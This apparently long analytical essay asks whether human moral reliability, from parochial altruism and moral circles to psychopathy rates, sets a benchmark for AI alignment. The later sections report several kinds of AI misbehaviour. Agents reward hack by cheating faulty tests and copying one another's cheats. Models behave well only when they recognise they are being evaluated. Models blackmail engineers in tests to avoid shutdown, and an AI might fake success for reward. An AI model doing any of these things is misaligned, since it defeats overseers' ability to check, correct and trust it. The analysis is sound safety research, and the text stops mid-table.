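If Choi and Bowles are right, the reward circuitry of people who favour their own group is working as selection shaped it to. That doesn't make the outcome good, because selection favours whatever spreads genes. Parochial altruists easily meet the standard of concern for people close by, and they usually meet the standard of absorbing local norms, since most groups praise loyalty. How they behave under orders depends on who gives the orders and who would suffer. In the worst cases, loyalty has helped to recruit ordinary people for genocide.

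People do worst on concern for outsiders, but how badly depends on the standard. Most people in these experiments showed some concern, since they gave foreigners nearly as much as compatriots. But if the standard is equal concern, most fall short, because favouritism is nearly universal, though small. In that case, the failure would look like a flaw in the design of typical human reward circuitry, rather than one confined to a callous minority.

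People still learn much of who counts as an outsider and how much that matters, since no gene could have prepared a child to treat a red T-shirt as a sign of group membership. In another of Böhm's studies, 236 Americans were somewhat more parochial when they divided money between two groups they saw as in serious conflict, such as Republicans and Democrats, than between two that got on better. The simulation can't represent this difference, because its people are parochial towards every other group or towards none. *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* (2026) studies altruism towards groups that are neither fully "us" nor fully "them". Nearly everyone may therefore be born ready to take sides, but which side they take, and whether they see the other as a rival or an enemy, depends heavily on where they grow up.

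## Who is left out of moral concern

Most of the beings a person could help or harm are neither allies nor enemies. A shopkeeper in Leeds has no quarrel with a farmer in Bolivia or a hen in a shed, but may never think about either of them. Philosophers use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings whose welfare a person thinks matters. If people are born with a narrow circle, ordinary reward circuitry produces too little concern for outsiders, however well parents raise their children. A different upbringing might produce a wider circle if people learn where to draw it.

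### Dividing $1,000

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured how evenly people spread their concern. Gallup World Poll interviewers asked nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries to imagine splitting $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. In two questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country and the other was someone closer, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion. In a third, one was a compatriot and the other could come from anywhere in the world.

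The closer person got about 63% of the money on average, and people favoured relatives most in 55 of the 60 countries. About 27% of respondents split the money equally, 60% gave the closer person more but not everything, 6% gave the stranger nothing, and the other 7% slightly favoured the stranger. So 6% failed to show concern for strangers if giving them anything is enough, and 66% failed if concern means not favouring the closer person.

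These splits depend on the weights α and γ that a person gives to insiders and outsiders, as in Böhm's formula. If each extra dollar does a recipient less good than the one before, a common model gives:

insider's share = α ÷ (α + γ)

Boyer-Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, point out that the task fixes the amount of altruism and tests only how people distribute it. Someone with weights of 0.4 for the insider and 0.2 for the outsider gives the insider 67% of the imaginary money. So does someone with weights of 0.04 and 0.02, who hardly cares about either person. Someone who would never give away their own money could split the imaginary money equally and count as a perfect universalist.

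Gallup's task also makes favouritism more visible, because respondents had to choose between two other people. In the 42-country experiment by Romano's team, participants chose between themselves and one partner. Compatriots got about two-thirds more than foreigners in Gallup's task, but only slightly more in Romano's.

Half of the respondents heard a version that asked what would be morally right, and this lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour those closer to them therefore seem to think it is right to do so.

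Average shares for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist. People in countries with tight kin networks shared less with strangers, and migrants from more democratic countries shared more than other migrants living in the same place, which suggests that people learn part of their universalism. But the effect of experience with democracy is statistically significant only in the corrected data, in which Cappelen and his coauthors reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. These respondents had seemed to favour strangers, and the researchers thought interviewers had recorded their answers backwards.

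### The bottom of the list

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked 117 Americans to place 30 entities in an inner circle of moral concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0). The average total was 44 out of 90, or about 1.5 points per entity. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by the participant's own group, admired people, stigmatised people and outsiders. Then came the more sentient animals, the natural environment, less sentient animals and plants. Villains ranked below plants, in last place, despite being human.

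The scores predicted behaviour, even though putting a forest in the outer circle requires nothing of the respondent. In later studies, people with higher totals said they were more willing to sacrifice themselves for others, and they volunteered more.

Some people openly rank whole nations and religions as less than human. In *The ascent of man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) showed Americans a picture of an ape-like ancestor turning into an upright modern human, and asked them to rate how "evolved" various groups were on a slider from 0 to 100. In the first study, 172 people rated Europeans and Japanese about the same as Americans, but put Arabs about 11 points lower and Muslims 14 points lower. The instructions said that some people seem no different from lower animals, which might have invited such answers, but another sample gave almost the same ratings without any instructions.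 In a further study, people who rated Arabs lower felt less compassion for an Arab teenager whom the police had treated unfairly, even after accounting for how much they disliked Arabs.

A low rating could still be an insult rather than a literal belief. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that people often treat others brutally because they see them as human rivals who deserve punishment, since people don't seek revenge on objects. Brain scans offer some evidence that the ratings measure more than hostility. In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues found that people's neural responses when rating how evolved a group was differed from their responses when rating how much they disliked it. Children also dehumanize outgroups, according to Zhou and Hare in *Adults and children blatantly dehumanize outgroups*, but by that age they have had years to learn it from adults.

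### The child in the pond

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin their clothes, but nearly everyone thinks they must do it. Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything comparably important, and that distance makes no moral difference. On this view, someone who buys clothes they don't need when the money could have fed a starving child abroad acts much like someone who walks past the drowning child.

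Few people live by Singer's principle. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* notes that people feel more obliged to save the child in front of them than one in poverty far away. If Singer is right, almost everyone with money to spare shows too little concern for outsiders.

The two cases differ in more than distance, though. The walker is the only person there, can see exactly what to do and has to do it once. A donor is one of millions, can't be sure the money will help and will find another child in need tomorrow. Singer answers that a crowd of idle bystanders at the pond wouldn't excuse the walker. The objection that the demands never end is harder to answer, because giving to the point of real hardship is a lot to ask of anyone.

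Distance itself may matter less than these other differences. In 2013 the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reported five experiments that varied a victim's distance while holding constant factors such as group membership, how directly people learned of the need and how much good they could do. Distance alone had no effect on how obliged people felt to help.

### Face to face, or born that way

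Pope and Turner think shard theory explains why a nearby child in trouble moves people more than distant suffering does. Adults mostly made children smile when the children were in front of them, so credit assignment strengthened concern for children in that setting. Seeing a child in trouble activates the concern strongly, knowing that a child exists somewhere activates it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere hardly activates it at all.

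The older explanation is that human minds evolved in small groups, when nobody could help a person a thousand miles away and strangers were often dangerous. Natural selection therefore didn't favor concern for people too far away to help, and it somewhat favored suspicion of strangers.

Shard theory and a simple evolutionary account both predict that most people will favour those nearby, so people with unusual childhoods are more useful for telling the two apart. One example would be a girl who talks by video every day to grandparents and best friends who live abroad. According to shard theory, she has been rewarded thousands of times for cheering up faces on a screen, so a distant stranger's face on a screen should move her more than it moves other children, but a written statistic should not. On the evolutionary account, she would love her grandmother but feel no more than usual for strangers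 abroad.

A more flexible evolutionary account would make the same prediction as shard theory. Genes might produce a mind that learns in childhood which people it can expect to deal with, and such a mind would also adapt to video calls. Nagel and Waldmann's results don't distinguish between the theories either, because both predict that people respond to what they can see. The evolutionary account predicts this because in small groups anyone visibly in need was also within reach.

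The Gallup data offer weak evidence that contact with distant people widens moral concern. Cappelen's team estimated that 20-year-olds share about 4.7 percentage points more with the distant person than 80-year-olds do, and younger people have had far more contact with distant places. But the two groups also differ in many other ways. City life should also bring people into contact with strangers, yet city dwellers were more universalist than rural people only in rich countries, and less universalist in poorer ones. If contact widens concern, the effect must depend a good deal on the kind of contact.

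### Dogs, pigs and people

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so if animals matter much, they are the largest group outside most people's moral concern. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness* (2026), more than 1,200 people in 33 communities generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, so lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason people leave animals out.

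*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) tested whether people start out putting humans first. The researchers told 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. The boats carried varying numbers of people, dogs or pigs. The table shows the choices when each boat had one passenger. Participants not included in the table said they couldn't decide.

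| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Save the person, not the dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save the dog, not the person | 28% | 8% |
| Save the person, not the pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save the pig, not the person | 18% | 3% |

Given a choice between saving one person and saving 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose the dogs and 61% of the adults chose the person. (Wilks and Caviola write that "almost all" adults chose the person, but their figure for dogs doesn't support this.) Children and adults gave similar answers about how intelligent each animal was and how much it could feel, so different beliefs about animals' minds don't explain the gap. The results were similar in a second, smaller study, in which participants said what a man who always does the right thing would do.

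Wilks and Caviola conclude that people probably learn the adult view, perhaps when they find out as teenagers what society does with animals. Marshall and Wilks (2025) discuss this narrowing of moral concern as a wider pattern in child development. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, also connect adults' human-centred judgements with the use of animals as a resource. If they are right, growing up can narrow the moral circle as well as widen it.

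The experiment doesn't establish that the narrowing is learned, because a trait can appear late without being learned, as beards do. The children showed no clear change between five and nine, so the narrowing must happen later, at ages the researchers didn't test. Children's fondness for animals may itself be learned, from picture books and family pets. In the first study, children who spent time with dogs favoured humans less than other children did. Most of the children were white and lived in cities, and a child who has grown up on a farm might choose differently.

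Children may also have answered less carefully than adults, which would make them look impartial. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Becoming Speciesist*. They told children and adults in the United States and Spain a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. When a person and an equally clever monkey were drowning, Spanish adults scored −0.60 on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to 1 (everyone saves the monkey), and Spanish children scored −0.18.

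If the children shared the adults' views, about 70% of them would have had to guess to produce that score (0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18). That much guessing should also have removed most of their other preferences. But they favoured a clever person over a less clever one almost as strongly as adults did (−0.31 against −0.37), so guessing can't explain the Spanish result. It could explain more of the American one, because the American children showed no preference between the two people.

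People disagree about whether the adult view is a failure at all. Many philosophers think a person's life is worth more than a dog's. But preferring to save a drowning person over a drowning dog doesn't justify keeping a hen in a cage to make eggs slightly cheaper.

### Errors in both directions

The crude face and voice detectors in Byrnes's model suggest how the same circuitry could lead a child to grieve for a toy and an adult to ignore a beggar. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* observes that the category people learn from these detectors reliably includes family members and excludes bacteria, with creatures such as flies in between.

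People sometimes feel sympathy for things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears. Byrnes also cites Blake Lemoine as an example, the Google engineer who in 2022 tried to help the chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient.

Errors in the other direction do more harm. *Social drives 1* describes five ways sympathy can fail, any of which could happen when a commuter passes a homeless man. She may not notice him. She may notice his sores but not his face, so that she never reacts to him as a person. She may see him as an enemy, or as too unimportant to raise her arousal. Or she may tell herself that he is doing fine.

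All five errors relieve unpleasant sympathy, and Byrnes thinks people drift towards them without meaning to. People may do this when they eat meat. In 2012 the psychologist Brock Bastian and his colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to animals they considered edible.

Other people's blame can make avoidance more attractive. Byrnes discusses a common complaint that people who do a little about a problem attract more criticism than people who do nothing. He explains that someone who chats with a suffering man and then strolls away appears not to care, while someone who was never there has revealed nothing to onlookers. A person who wants approval may therefore do better to stay away from people who are suffering than to help them a little.

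The model fits parts of Crimston's ranking. Villains rank last, as they would if people saw them as enemies, and animals that seem more like people rank above other animals. But the natural environment ranks above less sentient animals, although a forest has no face or voice. Concern for forests must have some other source, such as approval from other people who care about them or a love of beautiful places.

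### Wider and narrower

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that reasoning can extend moral concern beyond the limits set by evolution. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another, and since "because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, they have to give reasons that apply to everyone in the group. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's, it becomes hard to explain why a neighbour's should count more than a foreigner's, or why the ability to suffer should matter only in humans.

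Recent events seem to support him. Crimston and colleagues mention that Spain took steps in 2008 towards granting great apes a right to life, and that New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2012. Arguments can also change what individuals do. In 2020 Singer and fellow philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet reported an experiment with more than 1,300 university students. Some read and discussed an argument against eating meat, and the share of their campus meals that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. The share stayed at 52% among students who had discussed charity.

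Contact between groups may help too. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice, and part of the correlation may arise because prejudiced people avoid the groups they dislike. Byrnes thinks a blog post, or friends who begin to care about bees, can lead someone to care about bees, but that the same influences can also reduce concern.

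People drop others from their moral circles, sometimes quickly. Kteily and colleagues found that open dehumanisation rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing and after two Muslim men murdered a British soldier in Woolwich, both in 2013. During the 2014 Gaza war, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians and found similarly extreme dehumanisation on both sides. Slower social changes may also matter. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), a study of 36 countries, people had smaller moral circles where they trusted others less and saw more inequality and social breakdown.

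The long-run trend is harder to judge than Singer's account suggests. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that historians of moral progress overlook the groups that have lost moral concern and count only those that have gained it. People in many societies once felt strong duties to gods and dead ancestors, for example, and most people in rich countries no longer do. Singer could reply that gods and the dead have no welfare to protect, so dropping them corrected a mistake. But people who drop a group usually think they are correcting a mistake, and each generation tends to write histories in which its own views look best.

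The reply doesn't work for living people. Jews throughout Germany had equal legal rights by 1871 but lost their citizenship in 1935. Most of the policemen who shot Jewish families at Józefów had grown up in a country where Jews were their legal equals.

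## What failure rate would count as reliable for AI

Human reward circuitry is unreliable by the standard of equal concern for outsiders, which most people don't meet. People do much better by the least demanding standard, concern for people close by. Surveys of psychopathy suggest a failure rate of 0.6%, 1.2% or 4.5%, depending on the test and the cut-off. Whether developers could accept such rates in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) depends on how many agents there are, how much harm one can do, whether they fail independently and how soon someone notices a failure.

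If each of n agents has a chance p of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 4.5% | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any failure among 100 agents at 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is 120 times lower than 1.2%. With a million agents, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

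A company that hires 100 people at random has about a 70% chance of employing at least one psychopath, yet most companies of that size survive. A dishonest cashier can empty a till but usually can't bankrupt the business. A low failure rate matters much more when a single agent can do serious damage.

### Matching the limit to the harm

Aircraft regulators set stricter limits for worse failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives approximate limits for each level of severity.

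| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The strictest limit applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could fail, and it comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100, which gave a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each failure.

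A rate per hour isn't directly comparable with the share of people who are psychopaths, because a callous person doesn't do something terrible every hour. But the aircraft limit shows how much the number of agents matters. The world's airliners fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so at the limit of one failure per billion hours, they would have about one failure a decade. A million AI agents working around the clock would work 8.8 billion hours a year. If each caused one fatal accident per billion hours, together they would cause about nine a year.

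Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that society's tolerance for AI risk eventually be defined as a number that combines the probability and severity of harm. Developers would have to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The framework notes that no AI developer had defined its tolerance this way, and that in aviation the regulator sets the limit, not the companies.

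*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests one such limit, under which an AI system must not raise by more than Y percentage points the chance that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. The difficult part is choosing values for X and Y.

Many companies instead use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model count as too dangerous without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capability tests don't necessarily replace estimates of risk. A model that is able to help with an attack may almost never do so, and one with modest abilities may misuse them often. Companies might still prefer to measure capabilities, partly because risk estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions.

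*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would have scored higher if OpenAI had stated how much risk of such harm it would accept, ideally as a probability.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) likewise argues that AI safety frameworks don't adequately answer how safe is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that new AI safety practices often depart from established risk management. So there is no agreed acceptable failure rate for AI to compare with the human failure rate.

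### Screening people who handle nuclear weapons

The US military began its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to decide which people to trust with nuclear weapons. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), applicants had to pass a security investigation, a check of their medical history and behaviour, and an interview. Supervisors then kept evaluating them, and could suspend or remove anyone who seemed unreliable.

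Even after this screening, officials removed between 2.6% and 5.0% of the people in the programme each year from 1975 to 1990, according to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991). They removed about 66,000 people in all. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, and mental, physical or character traits for another 20%. Other reasons included alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions and a poor attitude.

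These rates don't show how many people had bad values. A submariner who smokes marijuana may care deeply about others, and a strict programme removes more people than a lax one. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* reports that in a similar programme at the Department of Energy, generally less than 5% of removals in a year involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals were administrative, such as when an employee retired. But the military figures show that officials expected to keep finding unsuitable people and planned for it.

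How much harm those people could do depended partly on how quickly officials found them. Officials removed 1,900 people in 1990. If they took six months on average to find each person, about 950 of the people they eventually removed would have been serving at once. If they took a month, it would have been about 160. The removals therefore don't support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving at any one time.

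Screening also missed some dangerous people. In January 1990, a technician certified to work with a submarine's nuclear missiles killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. GAO reports that his peers knew he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem killing people, but his supervisors in the programme never heard about it. A defence official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers.

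Delays could matter more with AI agents, which can do a lot of work before a supervisor reads a report. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that current institutions, designed by and for people, assume oversight at human speed is enough.

The military also requires at least two people to work together on sensitive tasks involving nuclear weapons, so that it doesn't rely on any one person. If 1.2% of people would misuse a weapon and pairs are formed at random, the chance that both people in a pair would misuse it is 0.012², or about 1 in 7,000. Two moderately reliable people can therefore be very reliable together, as long as they don't tend to fail at the same time.

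### A million copies of one model

Two copies of the same AI model give much less protection, because a flaw in one is probably also in the other. A simple formula from reliability engineering shows how quickly the protection disappears. Let β be the share of failures that have a common cause and affect both members of a pair:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1.2% and no failures are shared, the chance that both agents fail is 0.014%. If a tenth of failures are shared, it rises to 0.13%, about nine times as high. If all failures are shared, it is 1.2%, so the second agent adds no protection.

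Developers can run very many copies of the same model. Suppose training has a 1.2% chance of giving a model bad values, and the developer runs a million copies of that model. The table compares this with a million agents that each have an independent 1.2% chance of turning out badly.

| | A million independent agents | A million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 12,000 | 12,000 |
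| Chance that at least one fails | Almost 100% | 1.2% |
| Chance that all fail | Almost zero | 1.2% |
| Most likely outcome | About 12,000 fail | None fail |

Copies are safer if one bad agent is enough to cause a disaster, since there is a 98.8% chance that none of them is bad, but independent agents are safer if a disaster requires many bad agents or if good agents can stop the bad ones. Real copies fall somewhere between identical and independent, because they can behave differently when given different instructions or tasks.

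Nuclear engineers call the general problem common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines it as the failure of several redundant components because of a shared cause. In one of its examples, an emergency generator failed because of paint. If the painters had made the same mistake on the backup generator, neither generator could have supplied emergency power.

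Nuclear plant operators often try to show that a failure was isolated by testing the backup or pointing out that its parts are slightly different. The NRC doesn't accept a successful test as proof, because the cause may be poor maintenance, which could affect the backup later. Two AI models with different names could likewise share a flaw if one team trained both and overlooked it.

The FAA's rules are stricter still. With narrow exceptions, they don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. They also count a set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent. By that standard, a million copies of one model would count as a single component.

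Human society survives its psychopaths partly because people differ and keep each other in check. A callous accountant who steals usually works with others who will notice the missing money. Their genes, upbringing and interests differ from the accountant's, so they are unlikely to be callous too. If nearly everyone in the firm were equally callous, including the auditors, nobody would have much reason to report the theft.

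People can also fail together, for shared reasons. The policemen at Józefów had the same orders and comrades, and many slaveholders learned from the same churches and courts that slavery was right. Cases of psychopathy are fairly close to independent failures, but many of history's worst cruelties had common causes. In those cases, a large population did not protect the victims, because the people who should have intervened had often learned the same norms.

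### What tests can show

Developers might hope to establish a low failure rate by testing. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

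A developer could run a million copies of an agent for 3,000 hours each and reach three billion hours of testing in about four months, which aircraft makers can't do. But the trials have to resemble the situations the agent will meet in real use, and they have to be independent, because asking a million copies the same question reveals little more than asking a few.

Even a perfect set of tests may show only that one model rarely misbehaves. It provides little evidence about the reliability of the developer's training method, because the model is only one result of that method. Showing that the method produces a bad model less than once in 10,000 attempts would require about 30,000 separately trained models. Researchers who study people have a large advantage, because every child is a new result of the human process.

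An agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched can pass all 30,000 tests by recognising each one, and still misbehave at every opportunity in real use. If it mistakes one test in 100,000 for real use and misbehaves then, 30,000 tests have only about a 26% chance of catching it (1 − e^−0.3). People in experiments on power also tended to behave better when others could see what they did.

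This concern about AI has some empirical support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6's awareness that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but recognising the test removes one obstacle to doing so.

The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined design process in which they define what the system must do, check that the requirements are complete, and verify that the design limits the effects of any faults. This process is harder for an AI developer who can't fully state what good values are or find them inside a trained model.

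### When cheating spreads

Agents may not stay independent once they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. An agent cheated if it wrote code to get past the faulty test anyway, which researchers call reward hacking.

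When agents running a model called gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check, 94% cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 1.2% chance of cheating unprompted. If they never see each other's work, the expected number of cheats is 1.2. If instead everyone sees the first accepted cheat and 94% of the others copy it, there is a 70% chance of a first cheat, which would lead to about 94 cheats in total, so the expected number rises to about 66. Such a group has the disadvantages of both independent agents and copies, because it has many chances to start failing and then nearly all its members fail together.

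The agents could also fail from a common cause before any of them had cheated. In the first round of one experiment, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a line in the instructions that a manager might add without much thought, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got that line, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't get the line.

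An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated, possibly because a rejected cheat still showed them how to get past the faulty test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When one teammate in a group had cheated and the record didn't show whether the code had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

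Cheating can spread quickly in a large group. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw had spread through their shared library, and the group had received credit for the other 34 problems without solving them. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

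Vaid's results come from programming tasks with a faulty test, and cheating on such a test is much less serious than hurting someone. How far cheating spread also depended on the task. Vaid planted a cheat in networks of 256 agents, and on one problem the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The cheating rate also depended on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised it from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test every time. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three it shows only that the model's cheating rate on such tasks is probably below about 3.6%. That upper limit is still three times the rate of psychopathy that studies using Hare's checklists find in people.

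## Whether the human result carries over to AI training

Human failure rates are useful to AI developers only if AI training resembles human development in the ways that matter. Pope and Belrose think the resemblance is close enough, and that most of the differences favour developers. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Simple inborn rewards and crude parenting turn most children into reasonably decent adults.
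2. Developers control an AI's rewards, experiences and inner workings far better than genes or parents control a child's.
3. Developers should therefore be able to give AI good values at least as reliably.

The claim that human reward circuitry reliably produces prosocial adults holds up well for concern about family and friends, but much less well for how people behave when they follow orders or hold power. Some of the good behavior attributed to reward circuitry may also come from institutions. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference paper, describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that the norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI agents. An accountant who would steal if nobody checked the books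 may look honest all his life because someone always checks them, but an AI with the same values and no auditor would steal.

### What developers control

Pope lists three ways to influence someone: choosing what they see and hear, training them, and intervening directly in their thinking. Parents can do only a little of each. Developers can choose every document an AI learns from, decide which outputs to reward, and read or change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also return an AI to an earlier state and repeat an experiment exactly.

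Critics accept most of this. Sam Marks, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, agreed in a comment on Byrnes's reply that developers have better control over an AI's inputs and rewards than anyone has over a child's. The dispute is about how much this control achieves. Byrnes says he might need decades to explain why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana", whereas engineers could quickly explain why an aeroplane pitches left in thin air. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise says that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in interpreting them undermines it. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory within a decade.

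Marks worries more about the reward itself. Developers often reward what human evaluators approve of, so they may end up rewarding answers that only look good. Suppose an AI can't complete a task. It can admit this and earn nothing, or fake success. A fake that passes earns 1, and one that evaluators catch costs c. If they catch a share q of fakes, faking pays on average when:

1 − q > q × c

If evaluators catch half of the fakes, a penalty above 1 is enough to remove the incentive to fake. If they catch 10%, the penalty has to exceed 9, and if they catch 1%, 99. A penalty that deters a clumsy AI can therefore fail to deter one that lies better, which fits Marks's fear that the problem could appear suddenly as models grow.

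He also worries that an AI might come to value the evaluators' thumbs-up button. If the evaluators press it exactly when they are happy, an AI that wants the button pressed earns the same rewards as one that wants them happy, so training on those rewards doesn't favor the second AI.

Pope and Belrose argue that training would remove an AI's secret plan to kill people. They reason that gradient descent, the method developers use, adjusts each weight in the direction that improves performance, so it would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for something more useful. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. But he suspects this is because the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, the difference supports Pope and Belrose's argument as long as developers keep using gradient descent. A plan that barely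 reduces the AI's performance during training could still survive.

### Learning from text first

Babies have rewards before they have many concepts, but language models acquire concepts first. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward.

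The order of learning matters because credit assignment can strengthen only thoughts that are already there. A one-year-old has no concept of honesty, but a language model has been trained on countless examples of it before receiving any reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this makes human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness more likely to shape an AI's motives. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. However, an AI could still understand honesty without caring about it, as a skilled con man does.

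Imitation also works differently in humans and language models. Someone who hears a friend whistle can predict the next note, but they have to move their own lips to copy it, and they do so only if they want to. A pretrained language model just produces the text it predicts will come next. Belrose doubted that such differences matter for safety, but they might, because children mostly copy people they admire, while pretraining teaches a model to continue text by both good and bad people.

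Byrnes adds that RLHF approximates the preferences decent adults end up with, rather than copying the inborn drives that help to produce such adults. He guesses that the drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, which have little in common with an adult's sense of humour. Training an AI on adults' opinions of jokes might work very well, but the evidence for that has to come from AI, not from the reliability of a baby's rewards.

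### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude had to use software tools on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about rogue AI. It misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

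They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
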